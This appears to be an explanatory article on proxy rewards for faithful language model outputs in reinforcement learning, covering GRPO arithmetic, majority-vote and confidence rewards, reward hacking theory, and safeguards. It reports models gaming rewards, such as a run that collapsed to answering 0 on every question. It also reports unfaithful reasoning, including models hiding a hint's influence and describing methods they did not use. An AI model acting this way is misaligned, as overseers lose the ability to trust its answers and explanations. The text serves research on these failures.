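# Self-consistency and checklist signals as proxy rewards for faithful language model outputs

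## What faithfulness means and how reinforcement learning rewards it

Researchers call a language model's output faithful when it matches what it is supposed to represent, and they use the word for two different properties. An output has source faithfulness if the given documents or verified facts support every claim in it. It has reasoning faithfulness if the reasoning or explanation the model writes reflects what actually produced its answer.

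Developers want to train for both but can seldom check either one directly during training. Instead, they reward something a computer can calculate, such as agreement among several answers to the same question, the model's grade for its own work, or the share of checklist items that a second model marks as satisfied. These scores are easy to compute and sometimes useful. The main difficulty is that a model can also learn to raise them without becoming more faithful.

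### Two properties under one name

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article about Zac Goldsmith's run for mayor of London never gave the year of the election, but a model's summary said it was 2016. The year is correct, but the summary is still unfaithful on that point because nothing in the article supports it. Human annotators found unsupported material in more than 70% of the summaries. Over 90% of the details that came from outside the article were also false, though this may not hold for later summarizers. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept unsupported additions if they were true, but noted that the field had no consensus on this.

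Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the standard example of unfaithful reasoning, in which Claude adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The answer is correct and the method is valid, but Claude did not use that method to do the sum.

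That example shows the difference between three properties that people often confuse. Correctness is whether the answer is true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process. They worried about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. A court that receives a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive but false account of why the model made it may be worse off than a court that receives no account. An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing, such as "I chose B because the user hinted at B", which can accurately describe the model's reasoning even though a hint is a bad reason to choose B.

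A model can be unfaithful to its source in ways that look quite different in its written reasoning (its "trace", or chain of thought). *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified the traces of three frontier models on tasks that required faithfulness to a source. GPT-4o mostly overrode the source, and its traces discussed the document's structure without mentioning the override. Claude's traces looked responsible, but the model had replaced the assigned task with a safety evaluation, which a monitor could not detect without the original instruction. Checking only the traces would miss many of these failures, and checking only the outputs would not distinguish the two kinds.

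Which text counts as the reasoning also matters, because recent models write a long stretch of thinking before the answer that users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not in its answer, and in another 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. Rewarding candor in the visible answer therefore trains for something noticeably different from rewarding it in the thinking.

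### From a score to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it try outputs and scoring them. The model being trained is called the policy, and an output sampled from it during training is called a rollout. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action as the next token, and the policy's objective as maximizing expected total reward. Most commonly, the policy receives the whole reward as one number after the output is finished.

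The method that recurs most often in work on faithfulness is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with its siblings. One round goes like this:

1. The policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt. The DeepSeekMath team drew 64 per question.
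2. A program or another model gives each rollout a reward $r_i$. The score for doing the assigned job is the task reward. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a later reasoning model, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists fixed rules that checked the accuracy of the answer and the format of the output.
3. The training code turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how far that rollout lies above or below its group:

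$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. An update to the model's weights makes the tokens of rollouts with positive advantages more likely and the tokens of the others less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of each change, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

In a group of eight rollouts, five with a reward of 1 and three with a reward of 0, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.625 \times 0.375} \approx 0.484$. Each rewarded rollout gets $(1 - 0.625)/0.484 \approx +0.77$, and each unrewarded one gets $(0 - 0.625)/0.484 \approx -1.29$. Before rounding, the eight values sum to zero.

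If only one of the eight rollouts earns the reward, its advantage is about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38, so a rare success has a strong effect on the update. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Implementations such as the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) add a tiny constant to the denominator to keep it above zero. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also creates a bias, because it gives extra weight to questions that the policy gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the advantages, since the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor.

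When the reward comes only at the end, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a reward for correct answers does not favor faithful explanations. Suppose two of the five successful rollouts explain honestly where their answer came from and the other three make something up. Every token in all five, including the explanations, gets an advantage of +0.77. To favor honest explanations, the designer adds an auxiliary reward, which is any further score that supplements or replaces the task reward. This score enters at step 2, and the rest of the arithmetic stays the same whether or not the score measures what the designer intended.

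### Why faithfulness has no answer key

For a maths problem, the designer can store the right answer and compare the output with it. Source faithfulness can be checked against the document, but checking takes a lot of human labour. Maynez and colleagues trained annotators through two pilot studies and collected three judgments on each of 2,500 document-summary pairs. That is feasible for a study, but not for a training run that produces millions of new outputs. A model has to do the annotators' job instead, and it also makes mistakes.

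Reasoning faithfulness can't be checked against a source document. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. When people grade explanations, they are grading plausibility. A judge model that reads the same text has much the same limitation.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how little the text of a reasoning trace reveals about which steps mattered. They cut traces into steps, restarted the model from each step 50 times, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, two self-checking remarks read almost identically, but the first left that probability unchanged and the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. They then asked judge models, including specialized critics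 they had trained, to identify the steps that mattered. On problems like those used to train the critics, the best off-the-shelf judge reached only a ninth of the maximum score that measurement noise allows. The critics reached roughly half of that maximum on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10 to 20% of it on traces that ended in a right one. These main figures come from a small model's maths traces, and whether a step mattered is only part of faithfulness. Still, a judge that cannot tell which steps affected the answer is poorly placed to certify that the stated reasons were the real ones.

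Some published measures avoid the problem by checking consistency, which is easier. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) has a judge label a response 0, ½ or 1 for whether its trace contains the relevant information and agrees with its final answer, and calls the result faithfulness. The judges agreed with each other substantially (κ, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.752 in one comparison and 0.649 in another), which is good evidence that they labelled consistency reliably. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) explains why consistency is the weaker notion. A model that works through an intermediate step will produce a question, step and solution that each follow from the one before, but a model that goes straight from the question to the solution can also produce this chain by writing a step it didn't use.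 Only altering the step and checking whether the solution changes with it can distinguish the two models.

Looking inside the model does not yet supply the missing ground truth either. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the true causes of a model's behavior are usually unknown. It tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activations would help an AI agent predict which changes to a prompt would change the model's behavior. None of the tools did better than simply reading the transcript.

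An answer key compiled in advance also can't supply the reward, because whether an explanation is faithful depends on the model that gives it, and each training update changes the model slightly. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, give the example of Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If inserting the word "secretly" changes the model's answer to "to take credit", an explanation that cites the secrecy is faithful. The same explanation is unfaithful if it comes from a model that would have answered "to take credit" without the word, because the secrecy did not affect that model's answer. Cheah and colleagues conclude that the reward has to come from the model's own behavior at each step of training. They obtain it from counterfactual tests,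 which change the input and check whether the answer changes.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The designer wants a target property, here faithfulness, but training rewards a proxy that the code can score. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the target property stagnates or declines.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. In their example, a robot should clean three rooms, each worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true reward 1) has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true reward 2). If the proxy counts two of the three rooms, no such reversal exists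 among the robot's eight possible cleaning plans.

That reassurance no longer holds if the robot can act at random. If it always cleans the kitchen, which the proxy doesn't reward, and cleans the attic nine days in ten, the proxy averages 0.9 and the true reward averages 1.9. Switching to cleaning only the attic, every day, raises the proxy to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, across all policies that choose at random, a pair of rewards is safe from hacking only if one of them is constant. Language models also choose tokens at random, but the theorem shows only that hacking is possible, not how likely training is to produce it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical threshold. It counts a policy as hacking when optimizing a proxy that started out correlated with the true reward leaves the true reward lower than it was under the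 designer's initial policy.

How it goes in practice is the subject of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they appointed one large reward model as the "gold" standard, trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, and optimized policies against the imitations. The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning they fitted it with

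$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a proxy with a smaller $\beta$ tolerates more training before the turn. A penalty on drift, of the kind GRPO includes, worked in their setup like stopping early and did not raise the peak, although they warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. Gao and colleagues could see the turn because they had built the gold score themselves. A developer who trains for faithfulness has only the curve that keeps climbing.

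Developers' proxies for faithfulness fall mostly into three families. Agreement signals reward outputs that are consistent with one another. For example, the majority-vote reward gives a reward of 1 to every rollout whose answer is the most common in its group. Self-assessment signals reward the policy according to a score or verdict it gives its own output. Checklist signals use a list of separate criteria for each prompt, often weighted, and base the reward on the share that a verifier marks as met. The verifier is the model or program that decides whether an output meets a criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies checklist signals, which it calls rubrics.

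## Rewarding agreement among sampled answers

A language model that attempts the same maths problem several times, with some randomness in its sampling, often gives different answers. Taking the most common answer is usually more accurate than relying on a single attempt. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this method, called self-consistency, in 2022. It requires no answer key or training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, on the 134 hardest problems of MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. Single attempts were right 18.5% of the time, while the most common of 64 answers was right on 50.3% of the problems.

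Voting works when a model's wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over six wrong ones. A single attempt will probably be wrong, but the most common answer among enough samples will almost always be right. If the model instead gives one particular wrong answer half the time, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win the vote.

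### From a vote to a reward

In 2025 Zuo and colleagues moved the vote into the training loop, with a method called TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning). It treats the winning answer as if it were the answer key, so a model can train on questions that nobody has labelled, including the test questions themselves. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeRL*, use the same reward on problems that the model writes for itself. One round goes like this:

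1. The policy answers the same question $n$ times.
2. A program extracts the final answer $a_k$ from each rollout, usually from a box that the prompt asks for, and counts how often each answer occurs.
3. The most common answer becomes the label for that question.
4. Each rollout gets the reward

$$r_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_k = \operatorname{Maj}(a_1,\dots,a_n) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

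5. GRPO or a similar method turns the rewards into advantages and updates the model.

The "majority" answer is the most common one, and it need not make up more than half of the samples. Fang and colleagues break ties in favour of the shortest answer, while Wilson and colleagues choose the one that came first. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* takes the vote over 16 rollouts but trains on only eight, which gives a steadier label and reduces training compute.

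Researchers hope the trained model will match the accuracy of a vote in a single attempt. According to figures compiled by Wilson and colleagues, TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on three maths benchmarks from 35.3% to 65.0%, while training with true answers raised it to 62.0%. The comparison favours TTRL because its model was trained on the test questions and the other was not. In six settings where the vote-trained models were trained on separate questions, they achieved between 55% and 100% of the gain from training with true answers.

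Counting votes requires answers that a program can compare. Two related rewards need only the model's own token probabilities. Self-certainty, which Zhao and colleagues use in a method called INTUITOR, averages over the output how far each next-token distribution $p$ is from the uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary:

$$r = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_i)$$

Here $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the output. An entropy reward favors low values of $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, so it also rewards confidence. In a toy vocabulary of four tokens, a distribution of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% has a self-certainty of 0.43 and an entropy of 0.94. Sharpening it to 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% raises the self-certainty to 2.08 and cuts the entropy to 0.17. Neither number depends on which token gets the 97%, so a wrong answer gets the same reward as a correct one given with the same confidence.

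### A group in which the majority is wrong

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12. Of eight rollouts, five answer 15, two answer 12 and one answers 10. The vote picks 15. The advantages follow from the GRPO formula:

| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (wrong) | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 12 (right) | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 10 (wrong) | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

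The vote reinforces five wrong solutions and suppresses both right ones. Only the rollout that answered 10 receives the correct reward, because its answer is wrong and also differs from the wrong label. Zuo and colleagues call this a lucky hit and count it in the method's favour.

Lucky hits, where a wrong label still produces a correct reward, are more common when answers scatter. If three of eight rollouts give the wrong answer 15 and the other five give five different wrong answers, the vote picks 15 as the label, but five of the eight rewards are still correct because those five answers are marked wrong. A vote can therefore mislabel many questions but misreward a much smaller share of rollouts. Wilson and colleagues scored the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base by vote and by answer key, leaving out questions that the model got all right or all wrong, and the two methods disagreed on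 7.5% of responses.

### The prompt-level account

One view is that training a model on its own most common answer teaches it little and mostly makes that answer more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states this as a proposition about a single prompt $x$. Let $y^*$ be the answer to which the policy gives the highest probability. Under the majority-vote reward, gradient ascent drives $\pi(y^*\mid x)$ towards 1. If $y^*$ is wrong, the result is reward hacking, since the reward rises to its maximum while the probability of the right answer falls towards 0.

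Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% and a third answer 20%, and each round of training multiplies the odds of the most common answer by 1.5. After three rounds, the wrong answer has a probability of 77%. After ten, it has a probability of 98%, and the right answer has fallen to about 1%. A penalty on drift from the starting model would keep the wrong answer's probability below 100%, but it would still be the most common answer.

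On this account, training can raise the accuracy of a single attempt only to the level the vote already had. Evidence from training runs partly supports this. Wilson and colleagues found that 20 steps of training with the vote as the reward raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points when it answered once, but by only 2.6 points when it took a vote over 64 answers. Training with true answers raised accuracy by 26.2 and 9.9 points, respectively. Training on the vote therefore mostly made the model more likely to give answers it already favoured.

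The 2.6-point gain still needs explaining, as do some larger gains elsewhere. TTRL raised the 64-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, although sharpening alone should have left it unchanged. In the run by Wilson and colleagues, the untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. By step 20, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66 (19.7%), whereas resampling alone flips 7.3%. The run did not train on these problems, so the corrections came from training on others.

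### The batch-level account

The proposition treats each prompt as if it were training a separate model, but in practice every prompt in a batch contributes to one update of the same weights. Wilson and colleagues estimate that in batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 prompts for which the majority answer was wrong but at least one rollout was right. By a first-order estimate, the vote-based update still raised the expected accuracy on 82% of them, because the other prompts in the batch outweighed the wrong label.

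This works only if the errors from different prompts do not add up. Wilson and colleagues make the condition exact by comparing two updates computed on the same rollouts, $G_{\text{vote}}$ from the vote and $G_{\text{key}}$ from the answer key. Each is a vector with one entry per weight in the model, and they split the first into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{key}} + E_\perp, \qquad E_\perp \perp G_{\text{key}}$$

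The shrinkage $\beta$ is the share of the correct step that is missing when the update uses the vote. It acts much like a lower learning rate. The perpendicular part $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, which turns the update away from the direction given by the answer key. Its relative size is $R_\perp = \|E_\perp\| / \|G_{\text{key}}\|$.

Their Proposition 2 gives that size. A fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ prompts has a wrong majority. Each of these contributes an error vector to $E_\perp$, with typical length $s_{\text{err}}$. The coherence $\rho_{\text{err}}$ is the average alignment between pairs of these vectors, which is 0 if they point in unrelated directions and 1 if they are identical. With $s_{\text{key}}$ and $\rho_{\text{key}}$ defined likewise for the contributions that the answer key would have produced,

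$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_{\text{err}}^2}{s_{\text{key}}^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_{\text{err}}}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_{\text{key}}}$$

Take a batch of 256 prompts with 30% wrong majorities, equal typical lengths and an answer-key coherence of 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, $\rho_{\text{err}} = 0$ and

$$R_\perp = \sqrt{0.3 \times \frac{1}{1 + 255 \times 0.02}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3}{6.1}} \approx 0.22$$

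If the errors have a coherence of 0.045, the numerator grows to $1 + 75.8 \times 0.045 \approx 4.41$ and $R_\perp$ rises to about 0.47. Without shrinkage, those values turn the update by about 12° and 25°.

This is because about 77 unrelated errors of length 1 mostly cancel, leaving a sum of length about 8.8, while the 256 answer-key contributions share a slight common direction and have a sum of length about 39.5. The ratio of these lengths is the 0.22 above. A bigger batch widens the gap, because the sum of unrelated errors grows with the square root of the batch size, while the sum of anything with a shared direction eventually grows in proportion to it. At 4,096 prompts, the unrelated errors would turn the update by only about 3° ($R_\perp \approx 0.06$), but the coherent ones would still leave $R_\perp$ near 0.45, a floor that no batch size removes.

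The theory therefore leaves open whether real voting errors share a direction. Wilson and colleagues measured this on five models before training. For Qwen3-4B-Base, answer-key contributions had a coherence of 0.022 on prompts where the majority answer was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The voting errors had coherences of 0.0004 and 0.0002, respectively, about what a purely random reward produced.

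They also compared the directions of whole updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Even two answer-key updates from different prompts differ in direction, so they split the prompts in half and used the agreement between halves as the ceiling. To remove the noise from prompt sampling, they then applied a standard correction, which divides the vote-to-key cosine by the geometric mean of the key-to-key and vote-to-vote cosines. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the result is $0.360/\sqrt{0.371 \times 0.352} \approx 1.00$.

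| Model | Key vs. key (ceiling) | Vote vs. key | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

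On every model, the expected vote update points in the same direction as the answer-key update, within measurement error. The comparison excludes groups in which every rollout was right or every rollout was wrong, because the answer key gives no update for them, but a real run includes these groups. When Wilson and colleagues put them back for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine barely changed (0.985), but the misdirection in that batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

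Their label-flip test separates the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their structure. Starting from correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they first flipped some at random. The corrected cosine stayed at about 1 for flip rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. At 30% the estimate was 1.04, but the updates were too noisy for a confidence interval. Random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ still shrink the expected update to $1-2\varepsilon$ of its length, or 40% at a flip rate of 30%. The researchers then flipped similar fractions of the rewards, but targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. These errors had coherences of 0.042 to 0.048, and the corrected cosine fell to 0.77 at a flip rate of 10%, 0.29 at 20% and −0.13 at 30%. The negative value means the update had begun to point away from the correct direction.

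Confidence rewards have some of this shared structure, because they favour the same kind of response on every prompt. On the same responses, INTUITOR's corrected cosine was 0.90, or 0.97 after controlling for response length. On the two Llama models, the cosine after controlling for length was only 0.76 to 0.79.

These findings concern single updates, and most of the measurements were taken before training. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, for 26 steps, with two runs per reward. It came from the Qwen family, whose models can improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness. They measured raw gradients, which the optimizer rescales in actual training. Over nine steps, the voting errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Doubling the batch did not close the gap to the run that used true answers, so something other than misdirection within single steps must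 contribute to it. They state that matching updates do not guarantee matching outcomes, and they expect voting to fail where many prompts share a misconception or where a run revisits the same prompts until their errors build up.

### Collapse

Longer runs support the warning. Shafayat and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with a majority-vote reward can improve and then collapse, with accuracy falling while the reward stays high. Their majority-vote run with Qwen3-14B-Base ended at about 71% on MATH-500, a figure Wilson and colleagues read off a published chart. Training with true answers gave 86.5%.

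In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tracked the vote share, the fraction of rollouts that give the winning answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition. Under TTRL, the vote share rose much faster than it did under true labels and soon hit its ceiling. Accuracy levelled off at around step 125. TTRL finished at 22.1%, up from 7.5% before training, while training on the true answers reached 62.7%. The 62.7% is an upper bound rather than a fair comparison, because that model was trained on the answers to its test questions. The rise in vote share is more informative, since a developer without labels would see only that curve and could easily take it for progress. The run also revisits each of the 30 problems many times, which is one of the two conditions under which Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate.

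*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports the clearest failure, in a run that trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. Scores improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, the model's final answer was 0 for every question. One prompt asked how to prepare a sucrose solution from 100 g of water. The model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 g of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. Another prompt asked for the maximum speed of a wheel under a constant torque $\tau_0$ and a friction torque of $-k\omega$. The model correctly derived $\tau_0/k$, but again answered 0. Both rollouts earned the full reward because all the other sampled answers were also 0.

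Zhang and colleagues had raised this exploit as a hypothetical a year earlier. A constant is the easiest answer to agree on because it leaves no room for slips, rounding or differences in units. GRPO then keeps the policy from recovering. When a group is unanimous, the reward contributes nothing to the update. If one rollout in eight answers 68.4 g, it gets an advantage of −2.65 while the seven zeros get +0.38 each, so the update strongly suppresses the only correct answer. A small penalty on drift from the starting model did not prevent the collapse.

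The episode also fits the batch-level account. Ordinary mistakes cancel because they differ from one question to the next, but "always answer 0" is the same mistake on every question, so the errors share a direction and add up. Because the vote rewards whatever produces agreement, a model can start with incoherent errors and acquire coherent ones during training. Measurements taken before training, or in its first 20 steps, would not detect this change.

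### Which models can learn from a vote

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* compared several Qwen and Llama models, and only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pretraining, improved under voting without a later collapse. Self-certainty rewards led to collapse in every setting, and even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed on maths after roughly 200 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on maths under both rewards while its training reward went up. Wilson and colleagues found a corrected cosine of about 1 for this model and four others. The two studies used different training problems, but the contrast suggests that a good initial direction is weak evidence of how a long run will end.

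In a related experiment, the researchers replaced the true answers to a chosen fraction of prompts with the model's own most frequent wrong answers, the kind of mistake that voting makes. Qwen models kept improving on maths and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced. Llama models deteriorated at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. Llama's training reward on maths was nearly the same at every fraction tested, which suggests that the model fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

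The study attributes the difference between the two groups to reasoning faithfulness, in the weak sense that a judge model finds that the written reasoning supports the final answer. Trained on eight maths problems with true rewards, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its maximum training reward after 55 steps, by which point it had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Llama's samples were also more varied, so a lack of exploration does not explain its weaker result. But much less of its reasoning supported its answers, even when they were right, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers.

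The share of supported answers is a limited predictor because it clearly separated the models only on maths. On science it was high for all of them, and on graph puzzles Llama and the maths-trained Qwen model scored about the same. To rank the models correctly in all three domains, the researchers had to measure the variety of reasoning paths among only the supported answers. The comparison covers a handful of models, and each faithfulness score comes from eight prompts.

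An intervention gives somewhat stronger evidence. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 maths problems, using either full reasoning traces or final solutions only. When majority voting then supplied the reward, the model improved only if it had been trained on the traces. Training on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the gain from the traces but was not a substitute for them. The traces also raised the share of answers that the reasoning supported, but they probably made the model better at solving problems too. The experiment therefore shows that training on worked reasoning prepares a model for weak rewards, but it does not isolate faithfulness as the cause.

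### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to filter the questions. Fang and colleagues keep a question only if its vote share lies between a lower and an upper bound, and report that reward hacking appears when they remove this filter. The upper bound matters because dissenting answers get the largest penalties when the group is nearly unanimous, as the −2.65 above illustrates. However, it discards these questions whether the consensus is right or wrong.

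Yang and colleagues keep such questions but reduce their weight. They count the distinct answers in a group, and if the count is no more than a tenth of the group size, they multiply the advantages by a factor that is smaller when the answers are less diverse. With 32 rollouts, three or fewer distinct answers would trigger the reduction. They also weight votes by the model's confidence. The best version of the full method scored 23.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 22.1% for plain TTRL, so nearly all of the gap to 62.7% remains.

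Wilson and colleagues recommend using fresh, varied prompts and labels from the current policy. At step 20, frozen labels from the untrained model were right on 33% of prompts, close to the 35% for current labels, but they produced only 63% of the step obtained with the answer key, compared with 98% for current labels. Wilson and colleagues also cite work on wrong consensus. Lin and colleagues (2026) try to detect the period in which a mistaken vote drives out the correct answer. Yan and colleagues (2026), whose method is called selective-complementary reinforcement learning (SCRL), are among the researchers who supplement the vote with other signals or verifiers.

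A more ambitious safeguard evaluates the reasoning that leads to each answer. Zhang and colleagues cut each rollout into steps and, before each step, measure the probability the model assigns to each final answer in the group. Consistency is the fraction of these points at which the rollout's own answer is the most probable. Volatility is the position of the last point at which another answer is more probable, divided by the number of points. If a rollout has five points, numbered 0 to 4, and its own answer is the most probable at points 1, 3 and 4, its consistency is 3/5 and its volatility is 2/5. Rollouts with the same answer share a reward that rises with consistency and falls with volatility, so a minority answer with steadier reasoning can receive a higher reward than the majority answer.

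Before training, correct responses on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, had an average consistency of 0.82, compared with 0.24 for incorrect ones. As a training reward, the method, called CoVo, beat TTRL on MATH-500 by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 points with three models, or one or two problems out of 500. Zhang and colleagues also report that their reward stayed accurate for longer than the vote did, which may be the more useful result. In principle, the reward would also penalise the sucrose rollout, whose reasoning should make 68.4 g more probable than 0, but only while some other rollout still answers 68.4 g, because the method needs a rival answer for comparison.

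### Why agreement does not show that reasoning is faithful

The majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, so it does not favor a faithful derivation over an invented one. Agreement across rollouts does not fix this, because they all come from the same model and tend to share its biases. If a misleading hint in the prompt sways every rollout toward the same answer, the vote will be unanimous, and rollouts that never mention the hint will receive the same reward as those that disclose using it.

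Source faithfulness has the same problem. The summarizer that dated Zac Goldsmith's campaign to 2016 might well do so in every sample, since the date would come from its training rather than the article. Agreement among the samples would then reflect the model's confidence in the date without showing whether the article supports it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

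Path consistency comes closer to measuring faithfulness, since it at least connects the written steps with the answer, but it can also give the best possible scores even if the reasoning contributed nothing to the answer. Its first measurement comes before any reasoning, when the model has read only the question. A model that has already settled on an answer at that point and keeps it throughout gets a consistency of 1 and a volatility of 0.

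## Rewarding text from which the answer can be recovered

Majority voting uses only a model's final answer. Other rewards test whether the rest of the text leads to that answer. The training code withholds or changes some of the information the model originally had, then checks whether the same answer still follows from the text.

*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the failure this reward can catch. A model was given a video involving a golf ball and asked to choose the next action. Its reasoning suggested moving the ball to the tee, but it answered "hit ball with club", so anyone who read only the reasoning would have chosen a different answer.

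The methods share a basic recipe:

1. The policy writes a text, such as a reasoning trace, a long answer or an explanation, and gives an answer.
2. The training code builds a second prompt that contains this text but leaves out or rearranges something else.
3. A reader works out an answer from the second prompt, or estimates how likely the policy's answer is. The reader can be the policy itself, an older copy of it, another model or a fixed rule.
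4. The reward is higher if the reader's result matches the policy's answer or the correct one.

This reward catches text that contradicts its answer, but a model can still earn it with text that played no part in choosing the answer. For example, a model can settle on option C, write a paragraph of filler and finish with "so the answer is C", and any reader will recover C. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) treats two properties as separate: whether a verifier can deduce the answer from the reasoning, and whether the reasoning affected the answer.

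The filler can also look like good reasoning. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines shortcut reasoning as a plausible trace whose answer passes only while a hint or a flaw in the verifier is present. A reader could easily recover the answer from such a trace, so exposing the shortcut requires a different test, in which the hint is removed.

### Reasoning traces

Rewarding only correct answers can make a model's reasoning traces less consistent with its answers. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined Video-R1-7B, a model trained to answer questions about videos. On MMVU, a benchmark of expert-level video questions, 18.4% of its responses had sound reasoning but a wrong answer, and 2.5% had flawed reasoning but a right answer. Plain GRPO suppresses the sound reasoning in the first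 case and reinforces the flawed reasoning in the second.

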